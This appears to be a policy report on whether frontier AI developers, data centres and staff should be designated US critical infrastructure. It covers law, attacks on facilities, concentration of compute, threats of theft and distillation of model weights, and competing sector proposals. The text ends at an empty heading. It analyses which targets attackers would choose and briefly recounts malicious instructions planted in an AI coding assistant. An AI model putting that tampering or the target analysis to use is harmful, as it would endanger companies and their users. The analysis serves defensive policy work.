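# AI companies as critical infrastructure: why their facilities, staff and executives become targets, and how governments might protect them

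## What critical infrastructure means in law and where AI companies now stand

Governments use the term "critical infrastructure" for systems and assets, such as power grids, water systems and telephone networks, whose loss would gravely harm a country's security, economy, public health or safety. A newer question is whether companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) belong in this category and should receive similar government protection.

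The companies concerned are mainly frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models, and the cloud and chip firms that supply their compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run models. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck three facilities of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the American Security Project, a think tank, lists this as the first publicly confirmed military attack on AI-capable data centres. In the same year someone firebombed an AI executive's home.

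American law matters most here because, as Johnson (2026) noted in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, frontier AI companies and most of their computing resources are in the United States. Other governments define critical infrastructure differently. Britain, for example, added data centres in 2024.

### The statutory definition

Congress defined critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act, passed shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The definition, now at 42 U.S.C. § 5195c, covers physical or virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, economic security, public health or safety, or any combination of these.

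An asset is critical in law if losing it would do enough damage, but Congress named no industries and set no threshold for "debilitating". The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a report for Congress, shows how hard officials found this test to apply. After the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked states to nominate assets, its national database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and included petting zoos and water parks as well as dams and nuclear plants. A later, much stricter classified list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, with 88 in the top category. From 2009 DHS judged nominations for that list by deaths, economic loss, the length of any mass evacuation, and harm to national security. An AI data centre would probably have to qualify on economic and national security grounds, since an outage would rarely force anyone to evacuate.

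A system or asset can meet the statutory definition of critical infrastructure whether or not its industry has its own sector. Presidents added the sectors by directive for administrative purposes.

### The 16 sectors and the memorandum behind them

The current list of critical infrastructure sectors comes from the *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (NSM-22), which President Joe Biden signed in April 2024. It lists 16 sectors, each with one or two lead agencies, which are legally called "sector risk management agencies".

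| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
| Homeland Security with the General Services Administration | Government services and facilities |
| Homeland Security with Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Defense | Defense industrial base |
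| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture with Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Healthcare and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater systems |

A lead agency is its sector's everyday contact in the federal government. Every two years it assesses the sector's main risks and writes a plan to manage them. It also passes threat information to owners and operators, offers them technical help, and leads the federal response to certain incidents. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, is the lead agency for eight sectors and also coordinates the whole system.

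Biden also required CISA to keep a list of "systemically important entities", organisations whose disruption could cause cascading harm on a national scale. Federal agencies use the list to decide whom to help first. The government does not publish it, so a large cloud provider or frontier developer could already be on it without outsiders knowing.

NSM-22 is probably still in force, though its status since summer 2026 is harder to confirm. In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the national security adviser to review it within 180 days and recommend any changes or repeal. As of February 2026, the Congressional Research Service could not establish whether the adviser had delivered those recommendations, but a directive stays in effect while it is under review. In June 2026 the American Security Project still treated NSM-22 as the governing framework, and in August Johnson still counted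 16 sectors. Trump's order also made it federal policy for states and localities to take on more responsibility for preparedness, which is in tension with proposals for a new federal sector.

Creating a new sector would not require an act of Congress. The homeland security secretary periodically reviews the list of critical infrastructure sectors and makes recommendations to the president, and CISA has proposed a four-part test for candidates. The bar has been high in practice. In 2021, DHS considered sectors for space and for the bioeconomy but formally recommended neither.

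### What designation brings

Designation is a government's formal decision that a sector or facility counts as critical infrastructure. Its most immediate benefit is that federal agencies with limited resources give the designated industry priority. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told Johnson that the government places such an industry in a special category, as part of a function on which the population and the economy depend.

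Designation also brings services, which are often free. Johnson listed incident response, help keeping operations running, cybersecurity software and tailored threat intelligence. CISA's regional offices also send security advisers, who assess physical sites as well as networks. Under NSM-22, intelligence agencies that learn of a specific and credible threat to critical infrastructure must notify the relevant federal agencies, which then warn the target.

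Companies in a sector usually also exchange warnings through an information sharing and analysis centre, an industry body that runs an operations desk all year round, holds exercises and sends its members reports on threats. An industry does not have to be a designated sector to have one. Space companies, which have no sector, founded theirs in 2019. The food industry is a designated sector, but its companies closed their centre in 2008 for lack of users. AI companies could therefore set up a centre without waiting for a president to act, but no lead agency would have a duty to work with it.

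Two recent changes affect how much these benefits are worth. The first is that DHS abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council in March 2025. Since 2006 the council had let companies and officials discuss weaknesses in private, exempt from the usual rules on open meetings. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board was abolished with it. Geller (2026), in *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*, reported that the council's abolition drew a backlash from experts and infrastructure operators, and that DHS proposed a replacement in July 2026.

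The other change is in CISA's staffing. The administration's 2026 budget request would have cut the agency from 3,294 full-time employees to 2,324, but by November 2026 the policy had reversed. EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* reported a White House announcement that CISA was exempt from federal hiring limits, had added more than 200 people and expected to add over 400 more. A new sector would therefore rely on an agency that is still rebuilding its staff.

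### What designation does not bring by itself

Designation creates no binding security rules, so the power to compel a company has to come from some other statute. The American Security Project overstates the case when it says lead agencies have authority to set minimum security requirements. Biden told agencies to develop such requirements, but only "consistent with their authorities", and to draft a request to Congress where those authorities fell short.

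An industry can be designated as critical infrastructure without being subject to binding security rules. For years CISA enforced anti-terrorism standards at chemical plants under a specific law, which Congress let lapse in July 2023. Chemicals remained one of the 16 sectors, but CISA could no longer enforce the standards, and its inspectors could only offer help to plants that wanted it. Pipeline operators became subject to binding orders after a ransomware attack in 2021 shut down the Colonial Pipeline and disrupted petrol supplies on the East Coast. The Transportation Security Administration issued the orders using powers that Congress had granted long before but the agency had not used.

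Incident reporting is a partial exception. A 2022 law directs CISA to require certain companies in the critical infrastructure sectors to report serious cyber incidents. Under the rule CISA proposed in 2024, companies would identify the sector that best matches their business, and those above a certain size would have to report. A frontier developer that counts itself part of the information technology sector could therefore have to report even though there is no AI sector. DHS was still taking comments on the rule in early 2026.

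Designation does not bring armed protection either. NSM-22 leaves owners and operators with the primary responsibility for securing their own sites. The Federal Bureau of Investigation investigates terrorism and sabotage against infrastructure, and the Defense Department has a general role in supporting its defence, but the memorandum does not provide guards for private buildings. A designated company should expect to receive advice and warnings and to keep paying for its own physical security.

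### Which parts of an AI company fit

Advocacy groups have begun to define what an AI sector would contain. *The Invisible Backbone*, from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), divides it into four parts: the models and their specialised software; the data centres that run them; the chips, along with their factories and suppliers; and the platforms that deliver AI services to customers. One can add the staff, whom ARI's scheme leaves out.

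Existing critical infrastructure sectors already cover much of what AI companies do and depend on. The information technology sector includes hardware makers, software developers and service providers, which appears to describe most of a frontier developer's business. The communications sector covers the networks that link data centres to one another and to users. A developer that works for the military may fall partly within the defense industrial base. The energy and water sectors cover the power and water that data centres use.

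The American Security Project objects that data centres are scattered among several sectors and lead agencies, so no agency is responsible for studying their particular risks or leading the response to an attack. The objection has merit, but it is weaker than it first appears because Homeland Security leads both information technology and communications, which cover the core of the business. The divisions matter more where a data centre depends on a substation, which falls under the Energy Department, and a water utility, which falls under the Environmental Protection Agency.

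Model weights raise a different difficulty because the statute's definition, which Congress built around sabotage, does not obviously cover theft, the main fear about weights. The weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. They fit the statute's wording well enough as virtual assets, but the statute measures criticality by the effects of "incapacity or destruction". A thief who copies the weights leaves the original working, so no service goes down. The harm comes from what a rival or a criminal can then do with the copy, which could severely damage national security.

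The US framework is hard to apply to chip factories and data centres overseas. ARI notes that chip manufacturing is concentrated in clusters such as those in East Asia, where CISA's advisers have no authority. NSM-22 asks agencies to consider foreign dependencies and gives the State Department the lead in dealing with other governments, but these measures fall well short of protecting facilities abroad. The facilities that Iran struck in March 2026 were also outside the US. According to the American Security Project, no legal framework defines what the US government owes to privately owned, American-linked AI infrastructure in another country.

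People fit the legal definition of critical infrastructure least well. An engineer or a chief executive is not a system or an asset in any ordinary sense, and reading "systems" to include a research team would stretch the text. Infrastructure policy has tended to treat workers as a means of keeping facilities running. Biden asked lead agencies to help identify the workforce that each sector needs. In March 2020 CISA published advice on which infrastructure workers should be exempt from pandemic closure orders, and some states gave that advice legal effect. Neither measure dealt with threats to a worker's life or home. The American Security Project notes that no federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centres, and it attributes this to the lack of a dedicated sector. Designation alone would probably not change this, because it adds no power to require the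 checks.

Official language is still unsettled on whether AI companies are critical infrastructure. A government statement of December 2, 2026, which The Blaze quoted in *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026), named AI developers, cloud providers and chipmakers as one group and "our critical infrastructure providers" as another, but it also listed technology among the country's vital industries. Although a press release is weak evidence of legal status, this wording matches the law, under which AI companies fall partly within existing critical infrastructure sectors and no sector exists specifically for them.

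### Five positions

Advocates of a separate AI sector, including ARI, argue that the industry's risks are distinctive enough to need their own lead agency and standards. Sceptics would work through the existing sectors and focus on backup capacity and fast recovery, so that losing any one site matters less. Others regard frontier developers as closer to weapons laboratories than to utilities, and want governments to guard their sites, models and staff as they guard defence facilities. A fourth view, from deterrence theory, is that AI projects should stay open to sabotage, because a state that could make its project invulnerable might alarm its rivals into attacking first. Critics concerned about civil liberties object that special status could turn protest against a data centre into a security offence and give governments leverage over the companies they protect.

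People disagree partly about which loss matters most. Spare capacity helps in an outage but does nothing to prevent the theft of model weights, so people who fear theft tend to ask for guards and vetting, while people who fear outages ask for redundancy. The deterrence argument depends on a separate claim, that protection itself can be dangerous, which supporters of the other four positions either reject or leave aside. Supporters of all five positions still have to settle what a company should owe in return for public protection, which the 2001 statute does not address.

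## Why concentrated computing power and scarce expertise attract attackers

Whether AI companies need public protection depends partly on how attractive they are as targets. An attacker choosing a target has reason to consider how much depends on it, how few substitutes exist, how long it would take to replace and how exposed it is.

Dependence, substitutes and replacement time determine how much damage an attack does. Suppose an asset does D units of work a month, other assets can take over a share s of that work, and the owner needs T months to restore the asset. The lost work is then D × (1 − s) × T. Because the terms multiply, even a vital asset is a poor target for sabotage if a spare can take over at once or the owner can repair it overnight. Exposure affects how likely an attack is to succeed and the resources and risk involved in trying.

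The formula describes sabotage only. It does not cover theft, and someone who attacks for publicity may succeed without stopping any work at all.

### How concentrated compute and expertise are

The most recent concentration figure that Congress has heard is hard to interpret. CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*, an account of an April 2026 House hearing, gave Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud Platform a combined 63% "market share of data centers" without explaining the measure. All three are cloud brands, so the figure probably refers to sales of cloud services. If so, it is weak evidence of how much AI hardware the three companies own or how many buildings hold it.

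In *AI Chip Owners*, the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI converts every type of AI chip into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 processors with the same peak computing speed. On this measure, according to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimated that Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips.

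The companies that use AI computing power often don't own it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much compute the five leading developers were using in December 2025. The last column below shows each estimate as a share of the world total in operation, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put at roughly 16 million H100-equivalents for the same date.

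| Developer | Compute used (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

Individual sites have since become very large. By late November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 held about 1.48 million H100-equivalents, more than Anthropic had used in total eleven months earlier. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene had 1.02 million, and Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, had 0.82 million. The five largest sites accounted for 28% of the power capacity, in megawatts, of the 99 sites Epoch AI tracks. These figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. According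 to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

There is no comparable figure for expertise. Nobody appears to have published a sound estimate of how many people can do frontier research, and it's not clear how to count them, since companies keep staff lists private and much of the skill lies in teams. Pay provides some indirect evidence of scarcity. When Meta set out to catch up in 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay packages and, as Epoch AI noted, hand-delivered soup to them. Such offers suggest that employers consider a few people very hard to replace, but we can't tell from them whether there are hundreds or thousands of such people.

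### How the assets compare

Large data centres are attractive targets because they support important work, are hard to replace and are exposed to attack. The American Security Project counted more than 440 public-sector uses of AI whose outputs are the main basis for decisions with significant effects on citizens or national security. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported that Pentagon command networks run on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps. Spare capacity is scarce, and the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Building a new data centre takes from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). The buildings are also big, visible and impossible to move, and Kahn pointed out that their fences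 and cameras are meant to stop intruders on the ground, which leaves them open to attack from the air.

A damaged AI processor can be replaced, since it is one of millions and suppliers keep shipping more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put one supplier's deliveries of Google-designed chips in the third quarter of 2026 at the equivalent of 2 million H100s, more than the largest data centre holds. The factories that make the chips have no such replacement. La Nación's *Estos son los países que más albergan centros de datos*, citing Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, reported that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost all AI chips. TSMC opened an American plant in 2025, but the dependence on it remains. Finished chips mainly attract smugglers. Trade records for 2024 and 2025 are consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled to China through Malaysia.

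Attackers would gain little by destroying model weights, because a developer can keep backup copies, but they could gain more by stealing them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and in October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best of these trailed closed models in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. A stolen frontier model would therefore give a thief a lead of roughly that length in hacking, perhaps more if the thief used it to speed up further research. Weights are also more exposed than most secrets, since every site that serves a model needs a working copy. ARI warned that a flaw in one widely used model can spread through the software built on it, so an attacker who altered the model's weights without being noticed could harm many companies at once.

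Research staff are scarce and slow to train, and they live in ordinary homes, but harming one researcher would rarely stop a project because colleagues share most of the knowledge. Researchers and technicians are more useful to an attacker for their access, which a spy might obtain by recruiting, bribing or threatening them. Industry surveys cited by the American Security Project found that insiders caused five times as many breaches as outsiders. These surveys count only the incidents that companies notice and admit, so the ratio is a rough guide at best.

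Attacking an executive is the least effective way to sabotage an AI company, because the board can appoint a successor within days while the data centres keep running. A founder who personally controls the company or raises its money would be harder to replace, but even then the effect on research would be slow and uncertain. Yet someone firebombed an executive's home in 2026. Executives are well known, they appear in public, and many people see them as representing the technology, so an attack on one draws a lot of attention even if it barely disrupts the company's work.

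### What attackers want

To stop a service, an attacker has to disable more computing capacity than the operator has spare. The likely targets are therefore the data centres in the users' region and the power, water and network links those centres share. The drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf facilities disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps, although none of those businesses was itself attacked.

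An attacker trying to slow a rival's research would choose different targets: the largest training sites, the supply of chips, and possibly a few senior scientists. The motive is probably strongest for a state that is behind and cannot catch up by building more computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimated that one large Chinese data centre has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips, about a tenth of New Carlisle's. Some deterrence theorists think the threat of such sabotage could keep the peace between AI powers.

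A state in that position might prefer theft, which would make model weights, and the people and systems with access to them, its likely targets. A spy with hidden access to a developer's network would probably lose it by sabotaging the network, because an outage would bring in investigators. Some copying doesn't require a break-in. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, which it can collect as a paying customer.

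To coerce a government, an attacker needs a target whose loss would hurt the government itself and a credible threat to strike again. Data centres with military customers are well suited to this. Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack on the Bahrain facility was meant to identify the role of such centres in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies infrastructure choke points at King's College London, told Kahn to expect more attacks if data centres become hubs for military information. Utilities are also suitable targets. In 2024 CISA reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to American energy, water and communications networks for at least five years. According to the American Security Project, they intended to disrupt critical functions in a conflict over Taiwan. Data centres that depend on these utilities would go down with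 them, even if the hackers were not targeting data centres.

People who want to make a political statement need attention more than damage, so they tend to target executives, headquarters and building sites. The construction boom has created grievances. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues described protests in many American communities over electricity prices, water and the environment. Nearly all such protests are lawful, and they are poor evidence of how likely violence is.

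One attack can serve several aims, as the Gulf strikes probably did, which makes motive hard to read from the choice of target alone.

### What a company loses when its largest site stops

Anthropic at the end of 2025 is a convenient example because estimates of computing power exist for the company and its largest site at nearly the same date. Epoch AI estimated that the New Carlisle campus had 470,000 H100-equivalents on December 23, 2025. The assumptions here are that Anthropic was using the whole campus, that every chip there stopped, and that the company could not at first rent any computing power elsewhere.

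Anthropic would lose 470,000 of its 1.19 million H100-equivalents, or 39%. The loss ranges from 27% to 56% across the 90% range for Anthropic's total, not counting error in the estimate for the site. The world would lose about 3% of its operating AI compute. If new chips take six months to install instead of three, the estimated world total falls to 12 million H100-equivalents and the loss rises to 4%.

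The amount of computing lost depends on that share and on how long replacement takes. The table expresses the loss as the length of a complete shutdown that would eliminate the same amount of computing, also assuming that all other capacity stays constant.

| Time until the capacity returns | Equivalent full stop for Anthropic | Equivalent full stop for the world |
|---|---|---|
| One week (minor repairs) | 3 days | 5 hours |
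| Three months (major repairs) | 5 weeks | 3 days |
| 13 months (very fast rebuild) | 5 months | 12 days |
| 3.6 years (slow rebuild) | 17 months | 5½ weeks |

The repair times are illustrative. The 13-month figure comes from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), which covers the period from land clearing in February 2025 to 556,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, at an estimated cost of $18.6 billion. Most owners would need longer, because SpaceXAI builds unusually quickly and started next to an existing building.

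Growth would offset much of the loss. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. If Anthropic's remaining 720,000 H100-equivalents grew at that pace, the company would return to its old total in a little over four months, even without rebuilding the destroyed site. It would still have less computing power than it would have had without the loss, and a competitor that had lost nothing would have pulled ahead.

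A company could also rent computing power to replace some of what it lost. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone would cover nearly two-thirds of the loss in the example. The deal shows that large substitutes sometimes exist, even from a direct rival, but Anthropic was the only buyer for the whole site. After an attack, several companies might bid for the same chips, and governments might claim some for themselves.

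#### Training and serving

The harm from losing chips also depends on what they were doing. Developers save a training run's progress at intervals, so when a site fails they can usually resume from the last saved copy, provided they kept one elsewhere. The delay comes from finding another site with enough closely connected chips. Customers don't notice the failure, and the harm appears months later, when a model is released late. Much research is easier to move than a large training run, because experiments can often run at smaller sites. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

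Users notice within seconds when a site that serves them fails. But each copy of a model needs only a modest group of chips, so the developer can send requests to any site with spare capacity. Cloud partners provide further backup. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services, on capacity that may fall outside the developers' totals. Including it would add roughly 25% to Anthropic's total.

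A company can move chips between research and serving users, so it has some choice about where the loss falls. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between the two. If Anthropic's was too, taking the whole loss from research would cut its research capacity by 79%, while protecting research would cut the capacity serving its models, including the partners' share, by 53%. A commercial developer would probably protect paying customers first, so an attack on a site used mainly to serve customers could delay the next model.

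### Whether dispersal makes the companies safer

Compute is spreading out, and for the world as a whole it is largely true that no single site matters much. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that the 86 sites it then tracked held 44% of global AI compute, an average of about half a percent each. An attacker who wanted to cut the world's supply severely would have to hit dozens of sites, most of them in the United States. Some developers' compute is also well spread. At the end of 2025, the largest Google site in the data held about 210,000 H100-equivalents, at most 13% of what Google DeepMind was using.

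The largest single site, however, is growing faster than total AI computing capacity. The record for site size has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year, while total capacity grew 2.6 times in a recent year. If the world total kept growing at that rate from 16 million at the end of 2025, it would have reached around 38 million by late November 2026. Colossus 2 would then have held about 4% of it, against 3% for the largest site a year earlier. Colossus 2 serves Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as well as its owner, so one failure there would affect three companies. Using more cloud providers spreads a developer's risk only if the new capacity is in different places and the developer can move its work there.

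Outside capacity may also become harder to borrow. In an illustrative case from Epoch AI, which assumes that current growth continues, two leading developers start with 20% of the world's compute and expand it a third faster than the world total grows. They would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five, so the capacity available from others could shrink even as the total rises. Power shortages add to the problem. The American Security Project reported that an estimated 60% of the data centre capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May 2026.

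Knowledge seems to spread quickly, as the short lag of open-weight models suggests. AI systems are also taking over part of the work. The value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month. Both trends make losing any one scientist less likely to halt a project, though they may make a developer more dependent on its compute. They do less to discourage theft, because a spy could approach each additional person who understands a model's design, and each additional site that serves the model holds another copy of the weights to guard.

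## The case for making AI a critical infrastructure sector of its own

Two reports from summer 2026 make the fullest case for a separate sector. In June the American Security Project proposed one for AI data centres, and in August ARI proposed a much broader one in a report by Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov. Both start from the government's growing reliance on AI. ARI adds that frontier developers have commercial reasons to keep out competitors, criminals and dishonest employees, but that they protect only their own sites and systems. An attack by a foreign state could also spread through the power grid, shared software and customers' systems. No company can defend all of that alone, so ARI wants the government to organise the defence.

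### CISA's four-part test

The defence authorisation act for 2021 directed CISA to propose a method for choosing new sectors. Under CISA's proposal, a candidate should meet four conditions:

1. Its parts form a recognisable group and do a shared job for the economy, government or society.
2. Losing it would cause debilitating harm of the kinds that the 2001 statute lists.
3. Existing regulations, policies and governance structures do not adequately manage its sector-wide risks.
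4. It would benefit meaningfully from the coordination that designation brings.

ARI bases its case on this test. The American Security Project's arguments are relevant to all of the test's conditions, though it does not go through them one by one.

#### Whether AI is a coherent sector

ARI's proposed sector would include the organisations, facilities and technologies that exist mainly to develop, train, deploy or operate AI systems. Other infrastructure would be included if it were built specifically for AI computing or became an inherent part of how that computing operates. A power plant on a data centre campus and the communications links between AI data centres would therefore be included. Energy and communications would otherwise remain separate sectors.

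This definition is easy to apply to OpenAI or Anthropic but harder to apply to Amazon or Microsoft, whose cloud data centres run AI alongside ordinary websites and business software. ARI would have CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classify systems by how advanced they are, what people use them for and how much harm they could do. The American Security Project avoids most of the difficulty by including only the largest AI data centres.

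#### Whether losing it would be debilitating

Much of the evidence for a separate sector concerns adoption. ARI cites a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees said they used AI at least several times a week, and the American Security Project reports that over half of federal agencies are adopting AI agents, which act without step-by-step instructions. But using AI is different from depending on it. An official who drafts memos with a chatbot can write them without it for a week. Banks have used AI to detect fraud for more than a decade, since before today's frontier models existed, and many of those systems would presumably keep working if a frontier developer went offline.

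Cloud outages are better evidence of harm. Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies think tank, told Congress in written testimony that a simple misconfiguration in one Amazon cloud region in October 2025 disrupted payment apps, Delta Air Lines, AT&T and several global banks. The outage lasted less than a day and may have cost the world economy billions of dollars. But this was a failure of general cloud computing, so it supports a sector for data centres more than one for AI.

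The danger most specific to AI is that a single corrupted model could damage many organisations that rely on it. In July 2025 an attacker slipped malicious instructions into the official version of an Amazon coding assistant with 964,000 installations. According to ARI, the instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error. The case shows how far one compromise can reach, but ARI fears a corrupted model, and here the attacker tampered only with the tool built around one.

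#### Whether existing rules leave a gap

ARI compares AI with space systems and the bioeconomy, which President Biden left off the list of critical infrastructure sectors in 2024. It argues that regulators already covered the core functions of those industries, and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not distinctive. But AI, it says, has no regulator adequate to its risks and faces unusual threats, including poisoned training data, stolen model weights and distillation.

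The comparison with space supports a separate AI sector less than ARI suggests. Officials said they rejected a space sector because space was already so embedded in other sectors that a separate one made little sense. The same reasoning could apply to AI, which ARI itself describes as embedded in government, defence, finance, energy and information technology.

The threats that set AI apart are also mostly different from those that would make its loss debilitating. Theft and distillation are unusual threats, but they leave the service running. Power cuts and drone strikes can stop a service, but data centres of every kind face them. Tampering with a widely used model is both distinctive to AI and potentially debilitating, which gives ARI its best argument for a sector that includes the models themselves.

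The American Security Project identifies a gap in the physical security of data centres. Commercial clouds that host federal AI systems must meet physical security rules under FedRAMP, a government programme, but those rules do not extend to the private companies that make up at least 70% of critical infrastructure operators. A utility or hospital may therefore run important AI systems in a data centre with no federal security baseline.

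The government has begun to act on some of these risks without creating a sector. ARI notes that in April 2026 the White House science office told agencies to share information with companies about foreign distillation campaigns. An executive order in June set up voluntary testing of frontier models before release, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding. Neither measure deals with the physical security of data centres.

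#### Whether coordination would help

ARI expects a lead agency to write security standards with companies, put AI into the national plan for managing infrastructure risk and identify the AI companies that should get help first. To secure essential supplies, the agency would also coordinate use of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

The American Security Project puts more weight on links between sectors. It proposes a permanent group in which the agencies responsible for water, energy, communications and AI data centres would map their dependencies and run joint exercises. This might be useful for the electricity grid, for example. In September 2025 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, found that operators had inadequate models and procedures for connecting large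 data centres. Months later, data centres began disconnecting unexpectedly from the Eastern and Texas grids, and operators changed their practices in response. Better coordination might have brought those changes sooner. However, the agencies could agree to set up such a group without creating a new sector.

A critic quoted in ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026) complained that Washington has a habit of "naming something critical without building the machinery needed to protect it". Both reports already address part of this criticism by recommending new standards and funding as well as the label. Most of the protection they describe would come from the standards and funding.

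### How the proposals differ in scope

Montgomery has suggested a third version, which would combine data centres with cloud providers because the same companies own much of both.

| Proposal | What the sector would contain | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| ARI | Models and their weights, AI software, data centres, chips and chip factories, delivery platforms | Staff; power, water and communications networks that are not integral to AI computing |
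| American Security Project | The largest AI data centres | Developers' own offices and networks; chip factories; smaller data centres; staff |
| Montgomery | Data centres and cloud providers, with or without AI | Developers that rent their compute; chip factories; staff |

The two narrower versions would probably treat OpenAI and Anthropic as customers of the sector, since both companies rent nearly all their compute. Better security at the data centres would help protect their model weights, but the scheme would not cover copies on the companies' own networks. Google would differ because it builds frontier models and owns a cloud business.

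ARI's wider scope covers the threats most specific to AI, but it groups chip factories with software companies, which need very different kinds of protection. A sector limited to data centres would be more coherent, and CISA's leadership seems more open to it. In GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, acting director Nick Andersen described AI as a capability that depends on infrastructure, but called the data centres and communications behind it "probably critical". However, this narrower sector could do less about stolen or corrupted models.

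None of the three versions treats staff as people to protect. ARI asks Congress to have CISA audit "personnel security" at AI data centres, and the American Security Project worries about insiders with access to equipment, but both are concerned with what employees might do to a facility. These proposals would do little directly for a researcher under pressure from a foreign intelligence service or an executive receiving threats at home.

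### The April 2026 hearing

The House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee took up the question at a hearing on April 29, 2026. According to the committee's notice, *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Announces Hearing on Combating Cyber Threats to Telecom Networks* (2026), members wanted to know whether DHS had the authority, resources and structure to defend communications and information technology. The notice cited the strikes in the Gulf and said that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had publicly named 18 American technology firms as future targets.

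The chairman, Representative Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, shared the American Security Project's complaint that no agency clearly has the lead on data centres. Four witnesses then gave different degrees of support for a new sector:

- Montgomery supported a sector for data centres and cloud providers.
- Samuel Visner, who chairs the board of the space industry's information sharing and analysis centre, agreed, and called protecting data centres as critical infrastructure "absolutely necessary".
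- Robert Mayer of USTelecom, a trade group for telephone and broadband companies, saw a benefit in giving data centres their own coordinating council, the type of body through which a sector's companies deal with the government.
- Scott Algeier, who runs the information technology industry's information sharing and analysis centre, said that data centres were already part of critical infrastructure discussions and that his organisation had set up a special interest group for their operators.

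Accounts of Algeier's position differ. CyberScoop reported that he did not comment on a separate designation. MeriTalk reported that all four witnesses agreed when Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican, asked whether Congress should copy Britain, which treats data centres, space and telecommunications as separate sectors. Algeier may have agreed with the general idea without endorsing a particular American design. Either way, the hearing is limited evidence of what AI companies want, because no frontier developer or cloud provider testified.

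The hearing also showed that AI competes with other industries for the government's attention. Visner (2026) argued in his written testimony that all critical infrastructure depends on space, and pointed to more than 14,500 active satellites, though he declined to recommend a government structure. Montgomery proposed a space sector led by NASA. Supporters of cloud computing have made a similar claim, and some experts were disappointed when the 2024 memorandum did not make cloud computing a sector.

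These claims are a problem for advocates of an AI sector because the main immediate benefit of designation is priority, and each new sector leaves less of it for the others. Montgomery's version at least combines cloud computing and data centres in one sector. Biotechnology's supporters have another way to avoid the problem. Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a September bill that would give DHS 45 days to develop and carry out a plan to protect the industry within existing sectors. The department would later check which critical areas remained unprotected. Congress could write a similar bill for AI.

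### Which agency would lead

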